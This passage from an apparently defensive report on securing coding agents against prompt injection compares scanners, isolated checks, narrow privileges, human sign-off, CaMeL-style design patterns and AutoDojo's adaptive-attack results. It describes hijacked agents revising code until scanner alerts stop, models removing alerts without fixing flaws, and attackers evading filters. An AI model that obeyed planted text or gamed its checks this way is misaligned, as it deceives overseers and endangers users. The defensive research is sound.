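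| The same, with narrow privileges and human sign-off for a few grave changes | The same, and perhaps the limits | Actions inside the limits, and what the human reviewer reads | Hardly at all for actions outside the limits, but still for flaws in code | Mostly the project the agent is working on |

A trained model is a weak defence on its own because attackers can usually buy access to the same model. They can test an attack on their own copy as often as they like without the target company seeing the failures.

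Adding a scanner to the model's loop helps against accidental flaws, but it helps much less once the agent is following planted instructions, because the agent receives the alerts and can revise its code until they stop. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, models removed alerts without removing the flaws even without an attacker.

Separate checks avoid this problem if they run where the agent can't change their settings and some of the tests stay private. Auto mode's classifier applies a similar principle to an agent's actions. Anthropic withholds web pages, files and command output from it, so text planted there can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also runs the classifier when an agent hands work to a subagent. The subagent treats the agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a later check might wrongly treat the work as authorised by the user.

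A checker that explains its refusals can help an uncompromised agent find a safer way to finish its task, but the same explanations could help a hijacked agent evade the checker. A company might reasonably have the checker explain routine problems in detail and refuse the most serious ones without explanation.

Narrow privileges can keep an attacker from gaining anything by retrying. If an agent has no credential for the live database, every attempt to use one fails, so q in the formula is 1 and a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. This holds only if the limit has no gaps, and Claude Cowork's approved address was such a gap.

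Human sign-off works best when it is rare. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as Anthropic's testers did. It makes sense to reserve sign-off for things like releases, login code, new dependencies and changes to the checks themselves. The reviewer should see the change itself rather than just a summary, which a hijacked agent may have written.

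A company can also limit the damage from a failure by making an agent's actions reversible. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups these actions into units that can be undone, and its developers report a 100% success rate for undoing them in their own tests. Undoing an action would restore a deleted branch, but it can't make a leaked password secret again.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

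The strongest versions of the last design assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model. The principle behind them, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state it, is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

Meta's "Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, is a simple way to apply a similar idea. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities:

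- processing untrusted material
- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

If a task needs all three abilities, a person should supervise the agent. A typical coding agent has all three, since it reads web pages, works on private code and runs commands. A team could split the work between a session that reads the web without access to private code and another that edits the code without access to the web. But hostile text could still pass from one to the other in their notes. An agent with only two of the abilities can also write a vulnerability if it reads a hostile file and edits code, even if it can't reach anything private.

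Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that control how untrusted text moves through an agent.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
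| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Change the information that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data in the program, but not its steps |
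| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's request, once the model has used it | Influence the steps before its removal |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise this week's bug reports and email the summary to a colleague named Dana. A system like CaMeL would handle the request in three steps:

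1. A model that sees only the request writes a short program, which fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
2. A second model, without tools, reads the reports and writes the summary.
3. While the program runs, the system records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the policy allows data from that source to be used in that way.

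An instruction in a bug report to send the summary to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no such step. If the program took the recipient's address from a bug report, the policy could block the email. A sandbox usually can't block an email based on where the address came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message.

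The paper also identifies a weakness in CaMeL, which writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. Features inherited from Python make it hard to analyse a program in advance and guarantee where data will go.

In the email example, a hostile bug report can't change the recipient, but it can still distort the summary. That is a minor problem in an email, but the same weakness is serious in a coding agent because its output is the code itself. An agent could follow its plan, stay within its permissions and still write vulnerable code because of text in a hostile file. These defences therefore protect much better against harmful actions than against insecure code.

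Coding agents are also hard to fit into these patterns, because they often have to read the code before they can decide what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of the six patterns, the dual-model pattern, to a software engineering agent. In their safest version, the model that uses tools never receives outside code or documentation, only a formal description of what a library offers. The description must follow strict rules, such as a 30-character limit on each function name, which leave little room for a prompt injection.

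It also lets little advice through. A restricted agent might see the names of SnakeYAML's parsers but not the warning that the default one is unsafe. Protecting the agent from hostile documentation could thus make its code less secure, unless the company supplies security guidance from a source it trusts.

### What happened when the attacker adapted

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, first with a fixed attack from an existing benchmark and then with an automated attacker that adapts. The adaptive attacker had six rounds for each target and learned only whether its attempts had succeeded. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against four of the defences protecting an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

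| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters out suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so all four defences still helped. But PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, and by the retry formula it should have withstood any number of attempts, which proved badly wrong after six rounds of the adaptive attack.

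Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally held up better. Progent, which limits the agent to tools that suit the request, let through 7.7% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. CaMeL and another defence, ROPE, track where information came from, so rewording an attack doesn't get past them if their policies are correct. Four of the researchers who tested the defences also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

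The defenses made the agents less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text that the agents needed. DRIFT lowered the share by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, and from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL lowered it the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most seven points, so they look like better compromises for a team that can't accept CaMeL's losses.

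The attack's success also depended on whether the user's request specified the action. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of tasks that did, such as changing an address to a given value. It succeeded on 54.2% of tasks that left the action to outside text, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a given URL. An item the attacker adds to such a list can look like any other item.

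Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by allowing only read-only tools on many of the open-ended tasks, which also kept the agent from doing much of what the list asked. A developer who tells an agent to "fix the open issues" is making the same kind of open-ended request. Naming the issues and the files would probably make an attack harder with almost no extra effort.

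The underlying model also affects how well a defence appears to work. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an unprotected agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence tested on that model would seem excellent against that attack. This is a good reason to choose a resistant model, but not to rely on its resistance alone, because the attack didn't adapt.

The automated attacker in these tests also didn't know which defence it faced, so a determined attacker would be harder to stop. Ma and colleagues cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power succeeded over 90% of the time against many published defences.

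### Nobody has tested the whole pipeline

Ma and colleagues measured whether agents carried out an attacker's action and tested the defences one at a time. They didn't measure how often planted text leads an agent to write a vulnerability that then gets past a scanner, a separate reviewer and a person. Their main results come from banking, messaging and travel tasks rather than coding.

Research on limiting agents' commands has similar gaps. In one study that Rashidi reviews, a system that applies a strict policy before each tool call cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, but its developers assume that nobody has compromised the system itself. None of the isolation papers in the review tested its defence against the kind of attack that gets around most lists of forbidden commands. The AI Security Institute has run adversarial tests of monitors for coding agents and measured whether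 agents can escape sandboxes, but it lists these as separate projects.

The Pwn2Own hacking competition may be the closest thing to a test of a complete product. Contestants could study Claude Code, Codex and Cursor in advance, and an entry counted only if it broke a security boundary during ordinary use. Attacks that needed the user to turn off permission checks didn't qualify. According to Rashidi, a single flaw was enough to break Codex and earned its finder $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the companies already knew about. The competition shows that informed attackers can break these products, but not how often, or which design would have limited the damage most. It also didn't test whether scanners and reviewers would catch malicious code that an agent delivered.

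No published study appears to test an adaptive attacker against a trained model, a scanner, separate checks, narrow privileges and a human reviewer together. A useful test would give the attacker the same budget and tasks against each of the four designs, then record how many attempts the attacker needed for a first success and how much damage that success did. Because a pipeline that rejects every change is very hard to attack, the test would also have to count the ordinary work each pipeline completed.
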